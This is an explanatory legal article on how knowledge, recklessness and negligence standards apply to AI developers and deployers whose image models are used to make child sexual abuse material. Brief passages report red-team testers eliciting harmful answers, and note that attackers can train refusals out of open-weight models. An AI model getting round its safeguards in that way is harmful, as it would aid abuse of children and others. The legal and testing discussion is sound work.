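# Knowledge, recklessness and negligence standards for AI developers whose models are misused

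## Fault standards and the parties who supply a model

A person who uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model to make sexual images of a child, or of an adult who did not consent, will usually have committed a crime. The law is much less settled on whether the people and companies who supplied the model are also liable. Their liability depends largely on the fault standard, which is the state of mind or lack of care that someone must prove against them before a court will hold them responsible.

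In a hypothetical case, a man copies a photograph of his neighbour's nine-year-old daughter, fully clothed, from the family's social media page. He loads it into an AI image app and asks for a sexual picture, and the app produces one in which the girl is recognisable. The small company that runs the app had downloaded a model published by a larger firm and trained it further to make its pictures of people more lifelike. The man is the obvious defendant. The other possible defendants are the small company, the individuals who work there and the larger firm. None of them typed the request, and they may never have seen the picture.

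### The images in question

The girl's picture is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the United Kingdom it is illegal to make, possess or distribute such an image even if AI produced it, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The statute covers any "pseudo-photograph", an image that "appears to be a photograph", however it was made. US federal law also covers a picture altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports this material, identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025. The reported increase of 26,385% implies that the charity identified 13 the year before.

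The style of an image can also matter. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, for which German prosecutors and legal scholars worked through hypothetical cases, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) distinguish realistic images from artistic ones such as cartoons. A user in Germany who makes an artistic image and does not intend to spread it commits no offence. They doubt that this helps a supplier much, since a supplier generally cannot tell what its users intend.

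Abusive content also includes non-consensual intimate images, which in the AI setting are mostly fabricated nude or sexual pictures of real adults. In Britain, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) addresses the tools for making them, under the heading "purported intimate image generators". For questions of fault, the two kinds of content differ in how sure a company can be, from reviewing its app's output, that a picture is unlawful. A realistic sexual picture of a nine-year-old is unlawful on its face, but whether one of an adult is unlawful depends almost entirely on consent, which the picture does not show.

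### Five standards of fault

American criminal lawyers take most of their vocabulary from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt. Its drafters replaced words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, with four terms ranked from most to least blameworthy (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). Section 2.02, which contains these terms, has influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code, according to the law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). New Hampshire is one of the states that enacted the four terms (New Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*).

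The first four definitions below condense the text in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*. Strict liability makes a fifth standard.

| Standard | What someone must prove | What it would mean for the supplier of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result was the person's "conscious object" | The supplier offered the app because it wanted customers to make abuse images |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that a fact existed, or that a result was practically certain | The supplier was aware that customers were making abuse images and went on serving them |
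| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The supplier saw a serious chance of such images, perhaps in its own tests, and launched anyway without good reason |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | The supplier never thought about abuse images, though any reasonable supplier of an image app would have |
| Strict liability | No fault at all | The supplier answers for the image however careful it was |

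Under the Code, recklessness and negligence both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Recklessness also requires that the defendant was aware of the risk. The defence has some room to argue that the risk was justifiable, because a court must weigh it against the nature and purpose of the defendant's conduct, and an image editor has many legitimate uses.

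Proof of a higher standard satisfies any lower one, so a prosecutor who can show that the app company knew of the abuse has also met a statute's requirement of recklessness. Where a statute specifies no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness; negligence is enough only if the legislature has said so. The Code allows strict liability only for minor infractions called violations and for offences outside the Code where the legislature plainly intended it.

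The Code also applies fault to each element of an offence separately. This matters for suppliers because they release an app deliberately, so the dispute is about their state of mind towards what the user would do with it.

The levels of fault are less distinct in practice than in the table. American courts treat wilful blindness, which means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirming it, as knowledge. German law counts conditional intent, which means foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it, as a form of intent. A state of mind that an American lawyer would call recklessness may therefore be enough for an intentional crime in Germany.

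### Crime and tort

The girl's case could reach a court as a criminal prosecution or as a tort claim. In a prosecution, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the sentence may be prison or a fine. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. The girl would sue through her parents and would have to show only that her account is more likely true than not. If she won, the court could award her money and order the company to stop.

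The level of proof is separate from the fault standard, though people often confuse them. An engineer's email expressing worry about child abuse images might leave a criminal jury with a reasonable doubt about what the company knew, but still persuade a civil court of the same fact.

Criminal and tort law also tend to require different levels of fault. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners, notes that societies mostly reserve criminal punishment for people who acted deliberately. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that in Germany a person can commit the CSAM offence only intentionally, so a supplier who is merely careless does not commit it. Negligence and strict liability are more typical of tort law. Negligence is also easier to prove in tort than under the Model Penal Code, because the claimant need only show an ordinary failure to take reasonable care, not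 a gross deviation from it. A supplier can be negligent in tort whether it overlooked the risk or saw it and did too little.

### Primary and secondary liability

The person who commits a wrong bears primary liability, and someone who helps or encourages them to commit it bears secondary liability. In the German analysis, the man is the perpetrator because he set the production of the image in motion, and whoever is responsible for the model is at most an aider. Other legal systems usually start from the same position. It is less obvious for an app than for a downloaded model because, although the man chose the picture and wrote the request, the company's own servers made the image.

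According to Just Security, primary liability for most US crimes requires a prosecutor to show that the defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, whereas aiding and abetting typically requires an affirmative act done with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Supplying a tool that has many legitimate uses is weak evidence of that purpose.

Suppliers can become primary offenders through what they do afterwards. If the app company sold its users' prompts and pictures as data, aware that they included CSAM, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think it could itself be charged with distributing the material. In Germany, the charge would be against the person responsible for the company. A negligence suit is also a primary claim, because the girl would be alleging that the company breached its own duty of care and that the man's crime was the resulting harm, rather than that the company joined in his wrong.

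### Whose state of mind counts

The model cannot supply the missing mental state. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) note in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that AI systems are not persons, and courts do not have to determine what a system intended. A company is a legal person but has no mind, and legal systems disagree about whose mental states to attribute to it.

Suppose a content moderator at the app company reads a complaint about the man's account, understands what he is doing and leaves the account open to keep the subscription. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2013), US federal law attributes employees' knowledge and intent to the company and holds it liable for crimes they commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even if it told them not to. The Model Penal Code and many state codes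 can be narrower and may require misconduct by senior managers, in which case the moderator's conduct would not be enough to make the company liable.

The case is harder when the knowledge is divided among employees. Suppose the moderator has seen the complaints, an engineer knows that the filter fails on edited photographs, and the executive who could withdraw the feature has heard about neither. The Congressional Research Service describes it as somewhat uncertain whether a court may combine what each of them knows and attribute it to the company. Divided knowledge seems to be the more realistic situation for AI companies of any size.

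Under British law, a company's criminal liability used to depend on whether the offender was its "directing mind and will". The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that since 29 June 2026 a company also commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it. A head of product might well qualify, but the moderator would not.

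German criminal law applies only to individuals, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues place responsibility on the company's legal representative rather than its developers. German authorities can still impose a regulatory fine on a company when someone with management responsibility commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. SZA's *Reform of Corporate Fines* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €10 million for an intentional crime, apart from any profits the authorities recover. A government bill would raise that to €40 million, but it had not become law by the end of August 2026. A manager's failure to supervise staff can also lead to a fine. For the main offence, however, a German prosecutor has to find an individual with the necessary intent, whereas an American prosecutor may be able to charge the company based on what the moderator knew.

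### The supply chain

A developer trains a model, or adapts one by further training. A deployer offers a model to users through an app or service, whether or not it built the model. An open-weight releaser is a developer that publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can download and run the model. A user prompts the model. One company can hold several of these roles. In the example, the larger firm is a developer and an open-weight releaser, and the small company is a deployer that also became a developer when it retrained the model. The term "developer" also covers the offenders described in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, who train ordinary models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of one particular child, and sell the results to other offenders.

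Before release, a developer can learn more about its model than anyone else can, by inspecting the training data and by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model produce harmful output. Henderson and colleagues recount that OpenAI's testers got early versions of one model to answer questions about hiding self-harm and laundering money. A developer learns from such results what its model can do, but not whether any particular person has committed a crime. When another company runs the service, that company and its user both stand between the developer and the crime, and the developer may never find out about it. The developer can put safeguards into the next version, such as cleaner training data or training the model to refuse.

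The deployer is only one step away. It can log requests and pictures, change its filters overnight, close an account or shut the service down. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues infer a timing requirement from this control. On their reading of German law, state-of-the-art safeguards must be in place when the user gains access to the model, which for a hosted service happens with every request, so a filter that was adequate at launch may not be good enough a year later.

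For a model that users download, the relevant moment comes only once, at the download. OpenAI describes its own open-weight models as ones that people can run on their own infrastructure and fine-tune, that is, train further. The releaser does not see what users ask these copies to do, and it cannot repair or recall them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanies a family of open-weight language models, says that determined attackers could train away the refusals and that the company could not then add safeguards or revoke access. The releaser is one step from the crime when the user runs the published model unchanged, and further away when someone else has altered it first. If someone has altered it, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues expect criminal liability to shift mainly to whoever modified the model last, which in the invented case would be the small company, because the original developer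 is further from the user and the case against it is harder to make.

A supplier that cannot see what users do has a good answer to a charge that it knew about their misuse. It could still be found reckless or negligent, because those standards depend on what it foresaw, or should have foreseen, when it released the model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise suppliers to host their models rather than offer them for download, since hosting lets them notice abuse and act on it. But the logs that would let a company stop an abusive user would also be a prosecutor's best evidence of what the company knew, which gives a nervous company some reason not to keep them.

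## What counts as knowing that a model is being misused

Saying that a supplier "knew" about abuse can mean several things. The small company in the example might know that image models in general can produce CSAM. It might know that customers are using its own app to make CSAM, that the neighbour's account is being used this way, or that a particular picture on its servers shows a nine-year-old girl. Legal rules differ in which of these facts a company must know, and a company can admit knowing one while truthfully denying that it knew others.

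### From the technology to the single image

| What the supplier knows | How it might find out | A rule that can turn on it |
|---|---|---|
| Models of this kind can produce abusive content | Research and news reports | Negligence, because a reasonable supplier would have foreseen the risk |
| People are using its own model this way | Repeated complaints, or a run of account bans | Recklessness in continuing to offer the model unchanged |
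| A particular account is responsible | A complaint about the user | Aiding and abetting, which also requires purpose |
| A particular image is abusive | A moderator looks at it | The US duty to report, and offences of possessing or distributing CSAM |

Almost no supplier of image models could now plausibly deny knowing that such models can generate CSAM. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues call this well known for models that turn text or photographs into images. But that knowledge proves little about any one company, because every seller of an image model has it. A company's own test results are more specific, but they show only what its model can do.

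General awareness of misuse was not enough for liability in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists' use of social media. According to Just Security, the US Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and merely knowing that some people misuse a generic service does not meet that standard. Knowledge about particular accounts is harder to dismiss. It was at issue in *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case about an internet provider that kept serving subscribers accused of piracy.

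### Why crimes of content require some awareness

The US Constitution limits how far a legislature can drop the knowledge requirement from crimes of possessing or distributing forbidden words or pictures. *Smith v. California* (1959) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that made it an offence to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, whether or not the bookseller knew what was in it. The Supreme Court accepted that the Constitution does not protect obscenity, but it reversed the bookseller's conviction because of the ordinance's effect on lawful books. A bookseller who could go to jail over a book he had never opened would stock only books he had inspected, and nobody can inspect very many. The public would then lose access to books that the state could not have banned directly.

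The Court did not decide how much awareness is enough, whether an honest mistake about obscenity would be a defence, or whether circumstances might sometimes oblige a bookseller to investigate. It did not require a witness who had seen the bookseller reading the book, since a jury can infer knowledge from the circumstances.

*United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994) applied similar reasoning to CSAM. A video company had sold and shipped films of a performer who was under 18 when she made them. The federal statute punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped such a film, and on the most natural reading "knowingly" applied only to the shipping. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the defendant must also know that the film is sexually explicit and that the performer is a minor. Otherwise the statute would cover a courier who had no idea what was in the box. Courts also presume that a fault requirement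 applies to each fact that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal, and after *Smith* a statute requiring no awareness of age would have raised serious constitutional doubts. The Court treated producers differently because someone who films a performer is better placed to check her age.

Like the bookseller, the owner of an app that makes millions of pictures would probably refuse many lawful requests if any unlawful picture could mean prison, however careful the owner had been. But the company's own servers make the pictures, while the bookseller did not write the books, and software can screen far more pictures than a bookseller could read books. Although the company never meets the child, it received her photograph when the man uploaded it. American courts may therefore find the comparison with a bookseller less persuasive for an image app than for a site that only stores what others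 have made. Both decisions concern criminal punishment and do not settle what a claimant must prove in a civil suit over an app's design.

### Wilful blindness

The leading American decision on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied everything but the cosmetic features of a French company's patented deep fryer, using a sample bought in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that the design was a copy, and he failed to find the French company's patent. Pentalpha sold its fryers to companies that resold them in the United States. It was liable for inducing those companies to infringe the patent only if it knew that their sales were infringing.

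By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness would satisfy this requirement, and it set out a test with two parts:

1. The defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed.
2. The defendant took deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak, because a risk can be known without being highly probable, and an indifferent person need not make any effort to stay ignorant. It intended the two requirements to set wilful blindness above recklessness and negligence. Pentalpha met the stricter test, largely because it had kept its lawyer uninformed. The justices could think of no motive for doing so except to manufacture "plausible deniability".

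Justice Kennedy argued in dissent that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is untrue, and that such a person does not know it. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, since that may depend on why the person stays ignorant, as with a defence lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying. He objected that the majority appeared to endorse the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge without having heard from criminal defence lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) also describes the ruling as possibly reaching all such crimes.

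### Constructive knowledge

Constructive knowledge is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known, so the test is in effect a negligence standard applied to knowledge of a fact. Statutes and courts often signal it with the words "should have known". The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant believed or suspected anything.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains an offence, not yet in force, of supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The offence uses both actual and constructive knowledge. A supplier has a defence if it proves that it "did not know, and did not have cause to suspect" that the tool was of this kind, so an honest but careless supplier could be convicted. The Act is more lenient towards an internet service that merely stores a file for a user. The service commits no offence if it did not know what the file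 was when the user provided it and promptly removed it on finding out.

### A developer that skips testing

Suppose the small company retrains the downloaded model and launches its app without testing for abusive output. If nobody there thought about the possibility, the company was not wilfully blind, because nobody believed abusive output was highly probable. But it probably had constructive knowledge of what the model could do, since the problem is widely known.

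The case against the company is stronger if an engineer proposed a test and the chief executive cancelled it, writing in an email that she would rather not have the results on file. Cancelling the test was a deliberate action, and the email suggests that she expected bad results. The outcome in court is less clear if the company thought about testing but never got round to it. *Global-Tech* requires active efforts to avoid knowledge, but the justices also cited, without criticism, an appeals court ruling that covered a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate" signs that crime was particularly likely.

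Even cancelling the test would make the company wilfully blind only to what its model could produce. The test would not have revealed the neighbour or his request, so a court could treat the company as knowing about the model's capability and still find that it did not know of any crime. To be wilfully blind to its customers' conduct, the company would have to do something like discard complaints unread, or switch off its logs because it suspected what they would show.

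Unlike Pentalpha, the company may also have stayed ignorant for an innocent reason rather than to preserve deniability. Making CSAM is a crime even when the purpose is to test a model, so a lawyer might have advised against the test.

### Evidence of knowledge

Juries cannot observe a defendant's state of mind, as Kennedy noted in his dissent, and usually have to infer it from circumstances. For a developer, the most useful documents are likely to be its own test results and its system cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its risks and the tests they ran. A card that describes failures in tests for sexual content establishes that the developer knew of the weakness by a certain date. One that describes effective filters may help the defence. Outside research is weaker evidence of actual knowledge unless someone can show that the company read it, which is easy if the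 researcher emailed the findings to its safety team.

Evidence about users usually comes from the deployer. A complaint that identifies a user's account and describes what he is doing gives the person who reads it specific knowledge, although the law may not attribute that knowledge to the company. Stored logs don't by themselves show knowledge, because a company can hold millions of prompts that no employee has read. An automated warning that nobody has reviewed is a harder case, because software has flagged something that no person is aware of.

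Bans can help either side. Banning the neighbour would show that the company knew about him and acted. Hundreds of bans for the same behaviour would show that it knew people were misusing the app, and a prosecutor would ask why it had left the feature unchanged.

Warnings from the authorities may not prove that a company knew of specific misuse. Just Security recounts the 2014 prosecution of FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Prosecutors alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned the company about the practice. The judge asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. The government dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why. A plausible explanation is that warnings about an industry did not prove what FedEx knew about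 particular customers.

Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation, are dated records of what a company had found. They also lead to arrests. Techdirt, a technology news site, reports that police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, the chatbot developed by xAI, in some cases after the social network X reported them to NCMEC. Holding back reports can also be incriminating. When US prosecutors charged managers of the classified advertising site Backpage with facilitating prostitution, their evidence included a cap on the number of alerts the site sent to NCMEC.

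### The US duty to report

Federal law requires some of these reports. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A (*Reporting requirements of providers*, 2022), a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of facts suggesting an apparent CSAM offence must report them to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The offence need only be apparent, so a moderator who sees the girl's picture does not have to establish her age or identity first. Reporting is optional if the facts indicate only that someone may be planning an offence.

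The reporting duty applies to electronic communication and remote computing services. A hosted image app plausibly qualifies, but a developer that only publishes a model for download has no accounts to report. The statute does not require reports of sexual images of adults.

A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine. According to the current text of the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, Congress raised the maximum for a first failure in 2024 from $150,000 to $600,000, or to $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users. For later failures, the maximum is $850,000, or $1 million for a provider of that size.

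Under subsection (f) of the statute, providers need not monitor users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations. Constructive knowledge is therefore not enough to trigger the duty. A prosecutor might argue that wilful blindness is enough, but would struggle to base that argument on a failure to scan, which the statute expressly permits.

For intimate images shared without consent, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* avoids much of the argument about what a company knew. Since 29 June 2026, regulated platforms and search services in the UK have had to operate systems designed to remove such an image within 48 hours of a report by the person shown. A provider can refuse if it considers that the image does not qualify.

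### Whether a knowledge standard rewards ignorance

If liability depends on knowledge, a company can reduce its legal risk by learning less. Under Section 2258A, for example, a provider that scans its output and finds CSAM must report it or risk a fine, while one that never looks has nothing to report. Testing before release can also increase legal risk, since each failed test creates a record that a claimant may later obtain.

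The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly removes a company's incentive to avoid testing its models. It covers an executive who cancels a test because she expects bad results, but not a company that never suspected a problem. Recklessness and negligence standards remove more of that incentive, because a company can use its tests to show that it took care, and ignorance is no defence to negligence.

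Legislators could also make testing compulsory, so that failing to test would itself be a breach. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Curtis and Schiff, would require providers of certain AI systems to build in child safety and undergo independent audits. If those audits covered abusive output, a provider could no longer lawfully avoid learning about it.

A duty to test would be hard to impose fairly while testing is legally dangerous. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn describes red-teamers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs", because a successful test may produce illegal material. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but testers there can still be prosecuted under federal law. Pfefferkorn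 wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, which Newser reports she compares to the Justice Department's 2022 decision to protect good-faith cybersecurity researchers. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks for a safe harbour in state law, which also wouldn't protect testers from federal prosecution.

Britain has gone further, but only for testers the government authorises. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked", or faced significant legal risk, if they tested whether a model could make CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now let the Secretary of State create defences for authorised testers. The defences can cover offences involving both kinds of image, and the government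 can attach conditions and charge fees. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until the government has made regulations and authorised them. The sections do not stop a prosecutor or claimant from using test results to show what a company knew, so an authorised company might still prefer not to have them, even though it would lose its best excuse for not testing.

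Some checks avoid the legal problem. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes a procedure, announced in July 2026, for auditing a model's harmful capabilities without generating any output. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting CSAM, along with guidance for developers (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). As such tools become common, a company that never checked its model will find it harder to argue that the criminal law prevented it from doing so, and a court will more easily conclude that the company should have known.

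## Criminal liability for assisting a user's crime

Even if prosecutors could prove that the app company knew what the neighbour was doing and kept serving him, US federal law would usually not make the company his accomplice, because aiding and abetting also requires intent that the crime succeed. A jury may infer this intent from what a supplier knew and did, but American courts have disagreed since at least the 1940s about when it may do so. The early cases involved suppliers of sugar, morphine and telephone message services.

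### The act and the intention

US federal law punishes a person who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime as though they had committed it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant did something to further the crime and intended to facilitate it. The Court quoted an older formula, which says that an accomplice takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

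Justus Rosemond went with two others to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and someone on the sellers' side opened fire. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond was not the gunman, he had aided the separate crime of using a gun in a drug deal. The Court held that helping with any part of a crime, however slightly, satisfies the act requirement. But Rosemond also had to intend the whole crime, an armed sale, which required him to know about the gun while he could still realistically have walked away. The trial judge had not explained this to the jury, so the Court vacated the judgment.

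An image app easily meets the first requirement, because the company's servers make the picture. The rule on timing also works against a deployer, because it can refuse the neighbour's next request once it knows about him. An open-weight releaser that learns of a crime after the download has already given all its help. The rule that intent must cover the whole crime helps the defence more. The owner of an app that undresses women in photos might admit intending that use but deny ever intending CSAM.

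*Rosemond* also makes "intent" less demanding than it sounds. Someone who actively joins a criminal scheme with full knowledge of it intends the crime, even if he has misgivings. On that reasoning, the app company could not avoid liability by showing that it cared only about the neighbour's subscription. But the Court was describing active participants. In a footnote that FindLaw reproduces, it declined to say what would be enough to convict someone who helps only incidentally, such as a gun shop owner who knows how a buyer will use a weapon but does not care. An app company resembles the shop owner in serving every customer alike, but its app makes the illegal picture, while the shop owner only supplies the gun. No Supreme Court decision settles whether the similarity or the difference matters more.

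### Sellers who knew what their buyers were doing

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), prosecutors charged sellers of sugar, yeast and cans with joining a conspiracy to run 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York. Their evidence included sales that rose while the stills were running and conversations between sellers and distillers. One wholesaler had refused a customer credit because "your business is too risky". The US Supreme Court accepted that some of the sellers may have known where their goods were going, but ruled for them because the evidence did not show that they knew the distillers were conspiring with one another. Nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing of it. The decision covers only conspiracy, because prosecutors had not charged the sellers with aiding the distilling itself.

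Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiring with one of its customers. The customer, Dr John Tate, practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets in a little over two years and supplied them to addicts and dealers. The wholesaler offered 50% discounts on narcotics and listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the wholesaler that convicted doctors were using it as a source. The wholesaler stopped listing the largest lots, but later sent Tate a sticker suggesting that he anticipate his future needs and take advantage of the discounts.

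The justices distinguished the two cases partly by the goods sold. Sugar has a large lawful market that a seller can expand by advertising, while the lawful market for morphine is small, so discounts and bulk offers mostly increase illegal sales. They also relied on the wholesaler's encouragement of Tate and on its "stake in the venture", the profits it knew could come only from his illegal trade. In a footnote, they suggested that a seller might escape a conspiracy charge even after continuous sales to a buyer it knew to be a criminal, if it did nothing to encourage the purchases. An AI company that merely leaves an abusive account open could rely on that footnote, but one that emails the account holder an offer of discounted image credits would be in a worse position.

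The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria* (1967) tried to turn these precedents into a rule. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service and admitted that some of his customers were prostitutes. He knew about one because he had paid for her services himself. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he told the police. The court found his knowledge proved but his intent to further prostitution not proved, and it described circumstances in which a jury could infer intent from knowledge:

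- The supplier has a stake in the crime, for example because it charges criminals inflated prices.
- The goods or services have no legitimate use.
- The buyer takes far more than any lawful purpose would require, or illegal sales make up a large part of the supplier's business.

None of these applied to Lauria, who charged his usual prices for a service that nurses and photographic models also used. Direct evidence can make such inferences unnecessary. In the companion case, *People v. Roy*, the California Court of Appeal had evidence that the operator of another answering service had referred a supposed prostitute to someone as a source of business.

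*Lauria* threatens AI companies more than its result suggests. The court confined its holding to misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime to which prostitution belonged. It thought an answering service that knowingly helped customers distribute heroin or extort ransom might be guilty on knowledge alone. Making CSAM is a serious felony, and a court could well treat it the same way. If so, a deployer that confirmed what the neighbour was doing and kept his account open would get little protection from having no special interest in his crime. However, the remarks about felonies were not necessary to the decision, and the court expressly left open whether they applied to every felony.

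### A generic service with criminal users

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned civil liability for aiding terrorism. Willamette's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) recounts that an ISIS member killed a man named Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Turkey, and that Alassaf's family sued under a statute covering anyone who aids and abets terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to Mayer Brown (2023), the family alleged that Facebook, Google and Twitter had let ISIS use their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread its views. An appeals court allowed the claim to go ahead, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it.

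The companies had given ISIS the same services they gave everyone, which weakened the family's case. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* reports that the Court was not persuaded by the allegation that the companies had done little to keep ISIS off their platforms. The Court required conscious and culpable participation, and failing to police a service more aggressively did not meet that standard. Faegre Drinker (2023) notes that the Court did not insist on a strict connection between the help and the particular attack, so a company can be liable without having directly assisted the attack. In 2025 the Court took a similar approach to gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*.

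*Taamneh* gives the supplier of a general image model a strong defence against the accusation that it knew some users were criminals and should have done more. The defence is weaker once the company knows about the neighbour. The platforms in *Taamneh* carried material made by ISIS, and the killing took place elsewhere. An image app produces the unlawful image itself, in response to a request the company can inspect.

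### Backpage and FedEx

Two federal prosecutions show what kind of evidence can establish that a company intended to assist its users' crimes rather than merely knew about them. In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage and indicted seven people on charges including facilitating prostitution. The main charge required specific intent to promote or facilitate the illegal business, which Just Security treats as similar to the intent for aiding and abetting. According to the indictment, staff deleted explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing the ads, and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Backpage had also pursued this business after its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. A jury convicted three others in 2023, including Michael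 Lacey, a co-founder, whom it convicted only of money laundering.

FedEx, by contrast, was prosecuted for providing its ordinary service to online pharmacies. Prosecutors alleged that it kept shipping their drugs even after learning that the authorities had arrested or convicted some of the owners. Its competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial, and the government dropped the case in 2016.

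Just Security says the outcomes differed because of how specific the help was, whom it benefited and the main purpose of the business. The table applies these factors to a general image model and to an app sold for undressing people in photographs.

| Factor | Backpage | FedEx | General image model | Undressing app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the help was | Staff rewrote advertisements and coached advertisers | The same delivery service that every customer received | One tool for every kind of picture | A function that does the undressing for the user |
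| Whom it served | Mainly people selling illegal services | Mostly lawful senders | Mostly lawful users | People who want a nude picture of someone, often without that person's consent |
| What the business was built around | Income from prostitution advertisements | Parcel delivery | Illustration, design and photo editing | The undressing itself |

The general model looks like FedEx and the undressing app looks more like Backpage, but neither result is automatic. A supplier of a general model would look more like Backpage if it weakened its filters to attract users who want abusive pictures, or told customers how to word prompts to get past them. Failing to build a better filter would not have the same effect, because aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act. The owner of the undressing app might point to terms of service that require the consent of the person in the photograph. A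 jury would be unlikely to believe him if his advertisements invited customers to "undress any classmate", and that wording would also be evidence that he expected pictures of children.

The comparison is a limited guide to the law. The government dropped the FedEx case, so it ended without a judgment on whether a company that keeps serving known criminals can be guilty. The evidence against Backpage was unusually damning. Most AI companies that face this question will probably fall between the two, with a general-purpose product, a known group of abusive users and internal disagreement about what to do.

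### Rules that require less than purpose

Some legislatures have created offences for people who assist a crime without wanting it to happen. New York's offence of criminal facilitation applies to a person who believes it "probable" that he is helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and who provides the means or opportunity to commit it. The other person must then use that help to commit a felony. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, so it carries a much lighter sentence than aiding the felony.

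The supplier of a general model believes that some of its users will probably make CSAM, but not that any particular user will. It could argue that the statute requires a belief that a particular person is probably planning a crime, and that a statistical expectation about millions of strangers is not enough. That argument fails for the neighbour's account once a manager has read a credible complaint about it. The statute does not require the company to want the pictures made or to be certain that the neighbour will make them.

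The undressing app's owner probably believes that many customers lack the consent of the people pictured, so his more promising defence is that facilitation covers only help with a felony. If the state treats making or sharing a sexual image of an adult as a misdemeanour, helping with it is not facilitation. The owner would then risk liability mainly for images of children.

English courts have long accepted that a supplier can be an accomplice without sharing the criminal's aim. *Lauria* cites *Regina v. Bainbridge* (1959), in which a man was guilty as an accessory for supplying oxygen-cutting equipment to someone he knew intended to break into a bank. Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will be committed and that the act will assist it. Section 46 covers a person who believes that one or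 more of several crimes will be committed but does not know which. Both sections apply even if no one goes on to commit the crime. Under section 50, defendants have a defence if they prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances.

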